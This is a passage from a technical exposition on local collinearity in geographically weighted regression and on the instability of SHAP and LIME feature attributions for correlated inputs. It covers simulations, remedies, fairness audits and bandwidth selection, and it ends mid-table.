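Wheeler co-wrote one of the first large follow-ups, *A Simulation-Based Study of Geographically Weighted Regression* (Páez, Farber and Wheeler, 2011), which used extensive simulations with both constant and varying slopes. He and his coauthors concluded that a careful analyst can use GWR to tell whether a relationship varies. They also found spurious correlations between the coefficients and advised caution in interpreting them, particularly in small samples. According to Gollini and colleagues, they recommended against using GWR with fewer than 160 observations. The Georgia data, with 159 counties, fall just short of that number, while the bladder cancer data cover 508 areas.

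The total number of observations can be misleading, though, because each local regression uses only part of the data. For estimating an average, a bisquare window of 75 evenly spread neighbours is about as informative as 42 equally weighted areas. In the variance formula, σ²/n multiplies the VIF, so cutting the sample to a tenth increases the variance as much as raising the VIF from 1 to 10. The econometrician Arthur Goldberger coined "micronumerosity" for the problem of too few observations. Kang and Oshan (2025), in *Scale and correlation in multiscale geographically weighted regression (MGWR)*, think this problem accounts for much of the early criticism, and they consider samples of less than several hundred inappropriate for GWR.

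The most forceful reply came in 2016 from Stewart Fotheringham, one of GWR's inventors, and Taylor Oshan, in an article subtitled "dispelling the myth". In simulations with 2,500 locations, they found GWR very robust to collinearity. According to Kang and Oshan's summary, the main risk was an excess of false positives, meaning slopes that appear significant when they are not. Fotheringham and Oshan therefore proposed correcting for the large number of local tests and hiding the slopes that are insignificant after the correction, so that nobody reads a pattern into them.

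Kang and Oshan returned to the question with multiscale GWR, which gives each input its own bandwidth. They simulated data on two square grids of 625 and 2,500 places. On the smaller grid one of the two slopes was constant, and on the larger grid both varied. They changed the correlation between the two inputs and how strongly each input clustered on the map, and ran 100 simulations for each combination. The table gives the average percentage of places with a local condition number above 10. The clustering parameter is 0 when an input is scattered at random and approaches 1 as neighbouring values become more alike.

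| Clustering | Correlation between inputs | GWR, 625 places | MGWR, 625 places | GWR, 2,500 places | MGWR, 2,500 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.98% | 0.06% | 1.12% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.43% | 0.01% | 1.81% | 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.28% | 0.63% | 16.08% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51.33% | 4.69% | 58.98% | 2.40% |

Strong correlation or strong clustering alone caused few problems, but together they caused problems in more than half of the places in the worst case. MGWR nearly eliminated these problems and recovered the true slopes more accurately than GWR. Kang and Oshan found that both methods lost little accuracy until the correlations became very strong.

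The larger grid did not have fewer collinear windows under GWR. The comparison is loose because the two simulations also differ in their true slopes and noise levels, but it does not support the idea that a large sample removes local collinearity. A large sample helps mainly by putting more observations in each window, which reduces the variance that collinearity then inflates.

### What MGWR can get wrong

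Kang and Oshan found two errors that MGWR makes when inputs are both strongly clustered and strongly correlated. On the smaller grid, it chose too small a bandwidth for the slope that did not vary, so that slope falsely appeared to differ from place to place, although the pattern was not very pronounced. They warn that the local constant is vulnerable to the same error. This matters because some geographers interpret the local constant as the influence of a place itself, after allowing for the measured inputs.

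MGWR can also miss real variation. In one simulation with 2,500 places, a clustering parameter of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.9, it selected a bandwidth of 2,499 neighbours for a slope whose true value varied. The estimated map was almost flat, and the heterogeneity test gave a p-value of 1.0. The other slope kept its spatial pattern, so the model kept the rest of the fit stable by flattening one local effect. None of the local condition numbers was large, so an analyst who relied on them would have had no warning.

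Neither Fotheringham and Oshan's simulations nor Kang and Oshan's fully answer the 2005 paper. Kang and Oshan count places with a condition number above 10, but mirror-image maps can appear at much lower collinearity. A correlation of 0.75 between two standardised inputs gives a condition number of only 2.6. Kang and Oshan also simulate errors that are independent from place to place, while in Georgia errors with a spatial pattern produced correlations between the estimates as strong as −0.91 even though the inputs were uncorrelated. Few real models include every clustered cause of the outcome, so assuming independent errors is optimistic. However, Kang and Oshan measured how far the estimates were from the truth, which is the better test of whether a map is misleading, and they used many more data sets.

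### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to remove an input. In the Dublin data, the condition number was 41 for the ordinary regression and ranged from 33 to 107 for the local ones, each of which used the 109 nearest districts. Gollini and colleagues removed the inputs one at a time and found that the condition numbers fell noticeably only when they removed either of the two oldest age groups. Removing both age groups and the share of households renting from the local authority, three of the eight inputs, brought all the local condition numbers below 30. But this removes the inputs everywhere, even where GWR could have estimated their slopes well, and the remaining slopes may absorb part of the missing effects.

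Another option is to widen the window only where the data are collinear. Brunsdon, Charlton and Harris suggest increasing the local bandwidth until the condition number falls to 20. However, a wider window blurs the estimates because it averages over places where the relationship may differ. In the bladder cancer model, the two maps remained opposed even with a much wider window.

Ridge regression changes the estimator instead of the data. It adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of X′W(i)X before inverting it:

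b(i) = (X′W(i)X + λI)⁻¹ X′W(i)y

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The effect is easiest to see with bedrooms and bathrooms. Suppose both inputs are standardised, their correlation is 0.95 and their true slopes are £20,000 and £10,000. After division by n, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and 0.95 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 1.95 for the sum of the inputs and 0.05 for their difference. Setting λ to 0.05 raises them to 2.00 and 0.10, which reduces their ratio from 39 to 20.

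On average the ridge estimates are about £17,100 and £12,100. Ridge regression halves the random error in the difference between the slopes, but it also halves the difference itself. It adds no evidence about how to divide the £30,000. It steadies the estimates by pulling the two slopes towards each other, which is helpful if they really are similar but misleading if they are not.

Wheeler applied ridge regression to GWR in 2007, using a single λ for the whole map. Gollini and colleagues describe a version that calculates λ separately for each place and applies it only where the condition number exceeds a chosen threshold, so that estimates elsewhere avoid the bias ridge regression introduces. In Dublin every place exceeded the threshold of 30, so the method adjusted all of them. With either version, the analyst also loses the usual standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the mapped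 estimates.

The lasso, which Wheeler adapted to GWR in 2009, penalises the size of the coefficients in a way that sets the weakest to exactly zero. It therefore selects inputs as well as steadying the estimates, and the selected inputs can differ from place to place. It has the same drawbacks as ridge regression, and a zero on the map is easy to misread because the lasso may keep one of two nearly interchangeable inputs and discard the other because of a handful of observations.

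The choice between these methods can change the map of local slopes considerably. Gollini and colleagues applied several of them to crime rates in neighbourhoods of Columbus, Ohio, and compared the local slopes for income. The slopes from the locally adjusted ridge had a correlation of 0.92 with those from basic GWR, while the slopes from the lasso, which set 26 of them to zero, had a correlation of 0.62. The lasso slopes had a correlation of only 0.22 with those from the ridge with a single λ. The comparison was rough because every method used the bandwidth that suited the lasso, but it suggests that an analyst should report results from more than one remedy before relying on a local pattern.

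Bayesian varying-coefficient models estimate all the local slopes together and assume in advance that each slope changes smoothly over the map. Where the local data cannot separate two effects, the estimates rely on this assumption and on data from elsewhere. These models also give a consistent measure of uncertainty for the whole map, which GWR cannot do because it fits hundreds of separate regressions that reuse the same observations.

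Gollini and colleagues say that these models avoid the local collinearity problems of GWR. Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf were more cautious in 2005, noting that the question was largely unstudied. The main drawback is the computation required, and Gollini and colleagues wrote in 2013 that often only models with two or three inputs were practical. The results also depend on how much smoothness the analyst assumes. *Developing an information criterion for spatial data analysis* (2025) proposes a statistical criterion for deciding how strongly a model should favour similar coefficients in neighbouring places, since too much similarity would hide real variation.

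Spatial filtering also uses a single regression. Griffith (2008), in *Spatial-Filtering-Based Contributions to a Critique of Geographically Weighted Regression (GWR)*, multiplies each input by a set of map patterns and enters the products as extra inputs. The patterns are of the same type that Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf used in Georgia. If income's basic slope is 2 and its product with one pattern has a slope of 0.5, the local slope for income at any place is 2 plus 0.5 times the pattern's value there. Griffith reports that these coefficients have better properties than those of GWR.

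The difficulty is the number of possible products. A map of 159 counties has up to 158 usable patterns, so two inputs can produce more than 300 candidates for a regression with 159 observations. The analyst has to select a few, and searching so many candidates can easily pick up noise.

### Where the two sides now agree

*The GWR route map* (Comber, Brunsdon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure that both critics and defenders could accept. Its eleven authors include Brunsdon and Charlton, yet they criticise many published applications of GWR as inappropriate or badly specified. They advise analysts to fit an ordinary regression first and then MGWR, and to use a local model only if the results justify one. Analysts who go ahead should check for collinearity in each local regression and consider a penalised version of GWR if it is a concern. Kang and Oshan describe much the same sequence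 as the conventional wisdom, with MGWR replacing GWR as the default local model.

Both groups accept the central technical point of the 2005 critique, that local data can be collinear when the full data set is not. Comber and colleagues add that this can cause spurious changes in a coefficient's sign, as appears to have happened with smoking. Both groups also accept that small samples make the problem worse, but they differ on how many observations are enough. Comber and colleagues treat 160 as a loose guide and say that fewer can suffice if the relationship varies smoothly, while Kang and Oshan want several hundred.

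They also agree that the warning levels are rules of thumb that cannot replace judgement. The simplest of Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf's diagnostics, a scatter plot of one set of local slopes against the other, is therefore still useful. It needs only standard GWR output, and in the bladder cancer model it immediately showed a problem that the VIF of 1.53 did not indicate.

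## Correlated inputs and the attributions of a trained model

LIME and Kernel SHAP can keep collinearity out of their own regressions, but the developer trained the model on data from real loan applicants, in which some features were correlated. The training algorithm had to divide influence over the prediction among those features. An attribution may describe that division precisely even though the data gave little reason to prefer it to another.

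### Three models with the same predictions

Suppose a lender has two measures of each applicant's income, a from the application form and b from bank statements. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Three credit models compute the score as 2a, a + b and 2b. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 2, but the difference between 2a and 2b has a standard deviation of only 0.28. If the true relationship is a + b plus noise with a variance of 1, using 2a instead raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.02.

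For an applicant with a = b = 1, the three models give the same score but have very different SHAP values. Each pair in the table lists the SHAP value for a and then for b, measured from a reference average of 0.

| Model | Score | SHAP, features replaced independently | SHAP, features replaced conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 | (2, 0) | (1.01, 0.99) |
| a + b | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2b | 2 | (0, 2) | (0.99, 1.01) |

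The model the lender gets depends largely on the training method. Ridge regression favours a + b because it penalises the sum of the squared slopes, which is 2 for that model and 4 for the others. The lasso penalises the sum of the slopes' absolute sizes, which is 2 for all three models, so small quirks of the training sample determine which one it produces.

The attributions (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both correct. A lender that uses 2a ignores the bank statements, and an auditor can confirm this by changing b and rerunning the model. The mirror-image slopes that Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf found were more troubling because they were estimates of a relationship in the world. An attribution of (2, 0) is misleading in the same way only when somebody reads it as evidence that bank statements do not help predict repayment, or that the lender's next model will not use them either.

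### Which inputs to test the model on

The first set of SHAP values comes from keeping one measure of income and drawing the other from the whole reference set. This produces applicants with values such as a = −1 and b = 1. A gap of 2 between the measures is 14 standard deviations wide, so no such applicant will ever apply. The model 2a gives this applicant a score of −2 and the model 2b gives a score of 2, but neither score was tested against the training data.

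Conditional replacement avoids impossible applicants by drawing the missing feature only from people who match on the features still present. Among applicants with b = 1, the average value of a is 0.99, so adding b first raises the expected output of the model 2a from 0 to 1.98. Adding b after a changes nothing. Shapley's rule averages these two changes and gives b an attribution of 0.99, although b does not appear in the model.

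Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Suppose two credit models produce scores between 0 and 1 that never differ by more than 0.01 for realistic applicants. With conditional replacement, their average outputs for any subset of features also differ by at most 0.01, so their attributions will be close. Independent replacement provides no such guarantee. If a tenth of the filled-in applicants are unrealistic, the average outputs can differ by about 0.11.

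A dishonest developer can also exploit the gap. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Conditional replacement can expose such features because it tests the model only on the kinds of inputs it has to make real decisions about.

Researchers have argued for years over whether to use independent or conditional replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes two opposing positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all purposes, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement in risk management, because testing a model on impossible inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

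In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each side is right about a different question. Independent replacement is "true to the model" because it gives no credit to a feature the model never uses, while conditional replacement is "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, fitted to health survey data on 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Independent replacement gives BMI no credit, while conditional replacement gives it some and reduces the credit for the other features. Crediting BMI would misdescribe the model, but Chen and colleagues point out that doing so could help to detect bias, since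 a model may depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after the developer has removed it. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

Their case for independent replacement comes from data on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the SHAP value that independent replacement assigns to it. The result is still useful to an applicant who wants to know what the model responds to, but it assumes that people can change one feature without changing the features correlated with it.

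Chen and colleagues make the case for conditional replacement using real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and found that conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did. Independent replacement did about as well once they swapped the lasso for an elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty and so spreads the slopes over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while calculating conditional replacement took six hours.

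For an attribution audit of a deployed model, independent replacement is usually the better choice, because the regulator is asking about the lender's model, not about why borrowers default. An auditor who suspects a hidden proxy or a manipulated model has good reason to compute both kinds of SHAP value. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two in an audit of equal treatment, using four prediction tasks from US census data.

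### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Many reports reduce attributions to a ranking, such as a list of the most important features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three properties at once:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
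- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem has one premise, the Rashomon property, named after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of a crime. It requires that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. The models 2a and 2b satisfy it.

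To prove this, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it places either a above b or b above a. Say it places a first. Because it is stable, it also places a first for the model 2b. But 2b gives b the larger attribution, so a faithful ranking has to place b first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking places b first.

This is true, but it means little more than that one fixed ranking cannot match two models that rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the impossibility nearly restates the definition of its premise. It is harder to find out when retrained models actually reverse the order of two features.

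They have a convincing answer for two features, a and b, that play identical roles. If swapping a and b leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model reverses their ranking without changing the expected error. Any model that relies more on a therefore has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on b, as long as the model class contains both.

Caraker and colleagues go further and state that the property holds for any correlation above zero under a symmetric training algorithm. This is too broad, because their argument needs the two features to be equally important as well as correlated. It also relies on the claim that exact ties almost never occur, which has only an informal proof. Their Lending Club test shows why equal importance matters. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much,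 and the order of the two never became unstable.

The paper's numerical results also depend on assumptions about how training works. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree happens to split on a, it removes much of the error that b could have explained, so later trees are less likely to split on b. Caraker and colleagues express this as axioms about how often each feature appears in the trees, and derive that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − r²) times the attribution of the other, where r is the correlation between the two features. The table compares this ratio with the ratio of split counts they measured in simulations.

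| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The prediction works for the simplest trees at moderate correlation but is several times too high when the correlation is strong. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs, so the formula follows from the axioms, but the measurements show that the axioms describe real boosting poorly. This poor fit doesn't affect the impossibility theorem, which uses only the Rashomon property.

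### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, changing only the random seed, and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A pair's flip rate was the share of models in which the two features ranked in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if any pair had a flip rate above 10%.

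By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Part of this difference comes from the definition, since one unstable pair makes a dataset unstable and datasets with more features have more pairs. The survey also counts reversals between two features that barely matter.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect most borderline cases. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% would cross the threshold only 32% of the time. But pairs with true rates below the threshold can also cross it by chance. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% would do so 7.5% of the time, and in a dataset with 50 such pairs that behaved independently, there would be a 98% chance of at least one crossing. The survey shows that reversals are common in benchmark data, but the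 true share of unstable datasets could be higher or lower than 68%.

In one dataset on breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance reversed 48% of the time. Their average attributions were 0.940 and 0.901, so neither was much more important overall. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but reversed only 2% of the time. Some of the instability came from computing attributions for different patients in each run. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test patients the same, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

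Other studies also find that the problem varies with the data and the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares rankings of 47 features across retrained models. The average rank correlation was 0.917 for a linear model and between 0.76 and 0.79 for tree ensembles. It was lower for the tree ensembles mostly because the many unimportant features changed places at random. Different types of model agreed less about the most important features, even though their accuracies were within four percentage points. The average overlap between their top-five lists was 0.44, roughly the overlap of two lists that share three features.

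At the other extreme, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports on 27 models that predicted wine quality with nearly equal accuracy. The models came from two families, yet almost all had the same top feature for every wine tested. The data were fairly simple and probably contained little redundancy.

### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging the sizes of their attributions. If half the models are 2a and half are 2b, the average is (1, 1). With M independent models, the variance of the average is 1/M of the variance for one model. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, reports that a version of this method raised the stability of attributions from 0.339 to 0.925 on breast tumour data and from 0.840 to 0.964 on superconductor data. On California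 house prices, where the stability for a single model was already 0.97, the method added only 0.01.

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are in importance. For a 5% chance of reversing the order, Caraker and colleagues derive

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. Perimeter and area in the tumour data would need about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still reversed their order 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50 models, but it had only 50 models to draw from, so every average probably contained the same ones.

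To decide which features to report as tied, Caraker and colleagues use a Z-test. The auditor takes the difference between two features' attributions in each retrained model and computes

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the average difference over 25 models is 0.02 and s is 0.10, Z is 1. That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the auditor reports a tie.

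A pair that passes this test can still be unstable, because the test shows which feature matters more on average over many trainings, not whether the next model will agree. Caraker and colleagues suggest that such a pair has a flip rate of about 2.5% or less, but their own formula puts the flip rate near the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −Z/√M. With 25 models and Z = 1.96, this is 35%. To bring it down to 2.5%, Z would have to be about 9.8.

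Averaging attributions across models leaves some features tied. This matters little when two features are equally important, because their order would have been random anyway. The auditor also needs the lender's data and training code, and enough computing time to train dozens of models.

A more serious problem is that the average may not describe the model that makes the decisions. If the lender uses 2a, better bank statements don't help an applicant, even if the average attribution is (1, 1). Caraker and colleagues accept this and recommend that people debugging a deployed model report that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Like ridge regression in GWR, averaging makes the split between two effects more stable but adds no evidence about it.

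*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) makes a related proposal, that an explanation is more likely to reflect the data if equally accurate models agree on it. Disagreement is a useful warning, since getting both 2a and 2b shows that the data don't determine which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a set of ridge regressions would all give coefficients close to (1, 1) even if the true relationship were 2a.

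### Audits for proxy discrimination

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to audits that look for proxies, meaning features that stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. Suppose a credit model uses income and a postcode measure that is correlated with both income and race. An auditor flags the model if the postcode measure gets a larger attribution than income. If the two features are equally important on average, the auditor will flag half of retrained models. Two auditors who examine different retrained models will disagree half the time.

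The figure of one half does not hold under the theorem's stated condition, which is looser than equal importance. That condition allows the average attributions to differ by as much as one standard deviation. At that limit, the auditor would flag either 84% or 16% of the models, and the two auditors would disagree about 27% of the time.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable under collinearity". This is true of audits that use one model to draw conclusions about the lender's whole training process, but not of audits of the deployed model itself. Two auditors who compute SHAP values for the same model with the same reference set will get the same answer, and if that model relies on postcode, the applicants it scores bear the consequences. The lender cannot defend the model by showing that another seed would have produced one that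 relies on income. If anything, this suggests that the lender had an equally accurate alternative.

A lender that retrains its model after passing an audit can't assume that the finding still holds, and one that fails could keep retraining until it gets a favourable ranking. A regulator therefore needs to know which model the auditor examined and how many others the lender trained.

### Rankings of single cases

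The theorem and the survey concern global rankings, which average the size of each feature's attribution over many cases. An applicant who asks why they were refused needs the attribution for their own case. Caraker and colleagues argue that attributions for single cases are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over cases reduces the variation between models.

Averaging lowers the variance, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because averaging can also shrink the gap between the two features. Suppose there are four kinds of applicant in equal numbers and two retrained models with slightly different slopes. The features each have an average of 0, and their correlation is 0.8.

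| Applicant (a, b) | SHAP values, slopes 1.01 and 0.99 | SHAP values, slopes 0.99 and 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.02, 0.99 | 1.98, 1.01 |
| (1, 2) | 1.01, 1.98 | 0.99, 2.02 |
| (−2, −1) | −2.02, −0.99 | −1.98, −1.01 |
| (−1, −2) | −1.01, −1.98 | −0.99, −2.02 |
| Average size | 1.515, 1.485 | 1.485, 1.515 |

The global ranking reverses from one model to the other, but for each applicant the same feature has the larger attribution in both models. An unstable global ranking therefore does not show that the reasons given to individuals are unstable. To determine whether they are, an auditor has to compare each individual's attributions across models.

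Studies have often found that attributions differ between models trained for the same task. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same prediction, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two sets of SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types, such as a tree ensemble and a linear model.

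That second figure probably overstates the problem for models as similar as 2a and 2b. Thackshanaramana treats two predictions as the same if they give the same yes-or-no answer, so one model might be barely confident where the other is almost certain. Such models differ in more than how they divide credit between correlated features.

### What helps in both fields

More data makes the estimated slopes more precise in both fields. In a linear model with two standardised inputs, a correlation of 0.99 and noise of variance 1, the standard deviation of the difference between the estimated slopes falls from 0.45 with 1,000 training cases to 0.045 with 100,000. Drawing more copies for LIME has no such effect, because the extra copies provide no information about how the training algorithm split the credit between the inputs.

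More data does not stabilize rankings, however, if the true slopes are equal. The estimated order reverses half the time with either 1,000 or 100,000 cases, although the gap between the estimated slopes becomes too small to matter in the larger sample. An auditor who reports the attributions as well as their order would see how small the gap is.

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested how sample size affects agreement between models' explanations, using five datasets that included medical, credit and criminal justice records. They trained several of the best-performing models on increasingly large samples and compared their SHAP values, which varied widely with fewer than 128 cases and gradually converged as the samples grew. Agreement can improve without becoming complete, and Thackshanaramana argues that some disagreement between linear and tree models will remain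 however large the sample, because a linear model cannot represent interactions between features.

Thackshanaramana also argues that models of the same type will converge on the same SHAP values as the data grow. This argument fails if two features are exact copies. The models 2a and 2b would then agree on every real case, so more data could not separate them, but independent replacement would still give them opposite attributions.

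The strength of the correlation matters differently in the two fields. Only very strong correlations did much harm to the local slopes in Kang and Oshan's simulations, but in Caraker and colleagues' simulations, two features with equal effects swapped order about half the time at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. A weaker correlation helped only when the effects differed. With a difference of 0.2, the reversals disappeared at a correlation of 0.7 but still occurred half the time at 0.95. The threshold in between is uncertain, because at 0.9, with the same difference, reversals occurred 48% of the time in one of their experiments and never in another.

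Collecting more observations of the same kind can separate two closely correlated effects, but it takes many of them. Caraker and colleagues calculate that if an experiment changes one input while the other still moves with it, the number of observations needed grows as 1/(1 − r)². Going from a correlation of 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that number by 100. If the experimenter can change one input and hold the other still, as an auditor can with a model, the correlation no longer matters.

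## Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

The two sets of slopes for the imaginary road came from the same sales and differed only because they used different bandwidths. Users of GWR normally choose the bandwidth from the data, although this can give a poor choice. LIME also has a bandwidth, called the kernel width, but its software sets it with a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the model.

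### Bias and variance

Suppose an extra bedroom adds £30,000 to the price of a house at one spot on a long road, and that this amount falls by £1,000 times the square of the distance from that spot in kilometres. There are 100 sales per kilometre, the number of bedrooms has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and all other influences on price together have a standard deviation of £50,000.

An analyst estimates the slope at that spot from every sale within a distance h, weighting them equally. The average true slope inside this window is £1,000·h²/3 lower than at the spot, and this difference is the bias. The standard error is roughly £50,000 divided by the square root of 200h, the number of sales in the window.

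| Distance h | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | −£330 | £3,540 | £3,550 |
| 2 km | −£1,330 | £2,500 | £2,830 |
| 4 km | −£5,330 | £1,770 | £5,620 |

The total error is smallest when h is about 1.95 km. If the noise from other influences on price had a standard deviation of only £5,000, the best h would be 0.78 km. With the original noise but ten times as many sales, it would be 1.23 km. Without noise, the best window would be the narrowest one that contains enough sales to fit a line.

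In *On the measurement of bias in geographically weighted regression models*, Yu, Fotheringham and colleagues (2020) traced this trade-off in simulated data for 625 places. One of the three coefficients was constant, one rose steadily across the map, and one peaked in the middle. As they widened the window, the average bias grew steadily, while the standard error fell fast at first and then levelled off. The usual selection criterion gave a window of 50 neighbours, where both were low. Most of the bias was in the coefficient that varied most, particularly near the edges of the map.

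### How GWR chooses a bandwidth

With real data nobody knows the true slopes, so analysts cannot measure the bias directly. They judge a bandwidth by how well the model predicts the outcome. Cross-validation removes each observation in turn, predicts its outcome from its neighbours, and adds up the squared errors:

CV(h) = Σ (yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ(h))²

Here ŷ₋ᵢ(h) is the prediction for observation i from a model fitted without it. The observation must be left out because, if a house's own price helped to predict it, a very narrow window would reproduce every price almost exactly and always score best.

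The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) keeps every observation but penalises flexibility:

AICc(h) = n ln(σ̂²) + n ln(2π) + n · (n + tr(S))/(n − 2 − tr(S))

A smaller error variance σ̂² lowers the first term, which improves the score. S is the matrix that turns the observed outcomes into fitted ones, and tr(S), the sum of its diagonal, acts as the model's effective number of parameters. tr(S) rises as the window narrows, because each observation then has more influence on its own fitted value. With 100 observations, an increase in tr(S) from 10 to 40 raises the last term from 125 to 241. The narrower window would have to cut the error variance by 69% to compensate.

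*mgwr* (Oshan, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes software that offers both criteria and two relatives of AICc. These criteria remain standard, and *M-SGWR* (2026), which combines geographic distance with a measure of similarity, still uses them.

Neither criterion fully protects against overfitting. Farber and Páez (2007), in *A systematic investigation of cross-validation in GWR model estimation*, report that a small number of observations can heavily influence the cross-validation score. This happens partly because the score squares errors. If the model misses the price of one mansion by £500,000, that error counts as much as a hundred errors of £50,000, so the bandwidth chosen for a whole city may depend on which one best predicts the price of that mansion.

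Spatially clustered errors cause a different problem. Suppose aircraft noise lowers prices in one part of the city and the model leaves it out. A house under the flight path has neighbours under the same flight path, so a narrow window predicts its price better by lowering the local constant. Leaving the house out of the fit doesn't prevent this, because its neighbours share the missing cause. GWR then uses the same narrow window to estimate the slope for bedrooms, which makes that estimate noisier even if a bedroom is worth the same everywhere.

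### One bandwidth per variable

MGWR estimates its separate bandwidths, including one for the local constant, by a procedure called backfitting, which Yu and colleagues describe:

1. Fit an ordinary GWR to get starting values.
2. Take one variable and subtract the current contributions of all the others from the outcome.
3. Regress what remains on that variable alone with GWR, and choose the bandwidth that suits this regression.
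4. Do the same for every other variable, then repeat the cycle until the estimates stop changing.

Comber and colleagues applied MGWR to measurements of soil nitrogen at 689 points, the furthest two of which were 3,742 metres apart. In one version of the analysis, the bandwidths for clay and ammonium were close to that maximum distance, which suggests their slopes were nearly constant. The bandwidth was about two-thirds of the maximum for organic carbon and about one-third for silt.

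Yu and colleagues found less bias in MGWR than in GWR, but this advantage is not guaranteed. *Multiscale GWR using top down scale approaches*, a tutorial for an R package, includes a simulation in which backfitting did not significantly reduce the bias of the coefficients. The tutorial's explanation is that bandwidths are hard to choose for complicated patterns. Strong collinearity can also distort the choice of bandwidth, as in Kang and Oshan's simulations.

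Using a single bandwidth for each variable still assumes that its slope changes at about the same rate across the map. Geniaux (2026) proposes a multiscale method whose bandwidths adapt to location, and *A Top-Down Scale Approach for Multiscale Geographically and Temporally Weighted Regression* (2026) takes a related approach to data that vary over time as well as space.

### Bandwidth as a measure of scale

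Many statisticians treat a bandwidth only as a setting that improves predictions. GWR's defenders also take it to measure the distance over which a real-world relationship stays roughly the same. Fotheringham, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *On the notion of ‘bandwidth’ in geographically weighted regression models*, tested this interpretation by generating maps of slopes in three ways and recording which bandwidths GWR selected.

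The results partly support them. The selected bandwidth shrank as the slopes varied more and, usually less strongly, as neighbouring slopes became more alike. But it grew when Fotheringham and colleagues added noise to the outcome. A large bandwidth can therefore mean that a relationship is constant, that it varies without much spatial pattern, or that it is too weak to measure locally. The soil data alone do not show which of these explains the bandwidth for clay.

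The simulations all used 400 places, so they did not test the effect of sample size. In the bedroom example, more sales shortened the best distance, even though buyers' preferences were the same. Bandwidths from two studies can therefore be compared as measures of scale only if the data are similarly noisy and dense.

Researchers can now also estimate how precisely the data determine a bandwidth. *Measuring Bandwidth Uncertainty in Multiscale Geographically Weighted Regression Using Akaike Weights* (Li, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2020) bases its bandwidth intervals on differences in AICc, the selection criterion. A candidate bandwidth with an AICc Δ above the lowest value has an Akaike weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2). The figures below are invented.

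| Neighbours | Δ | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|
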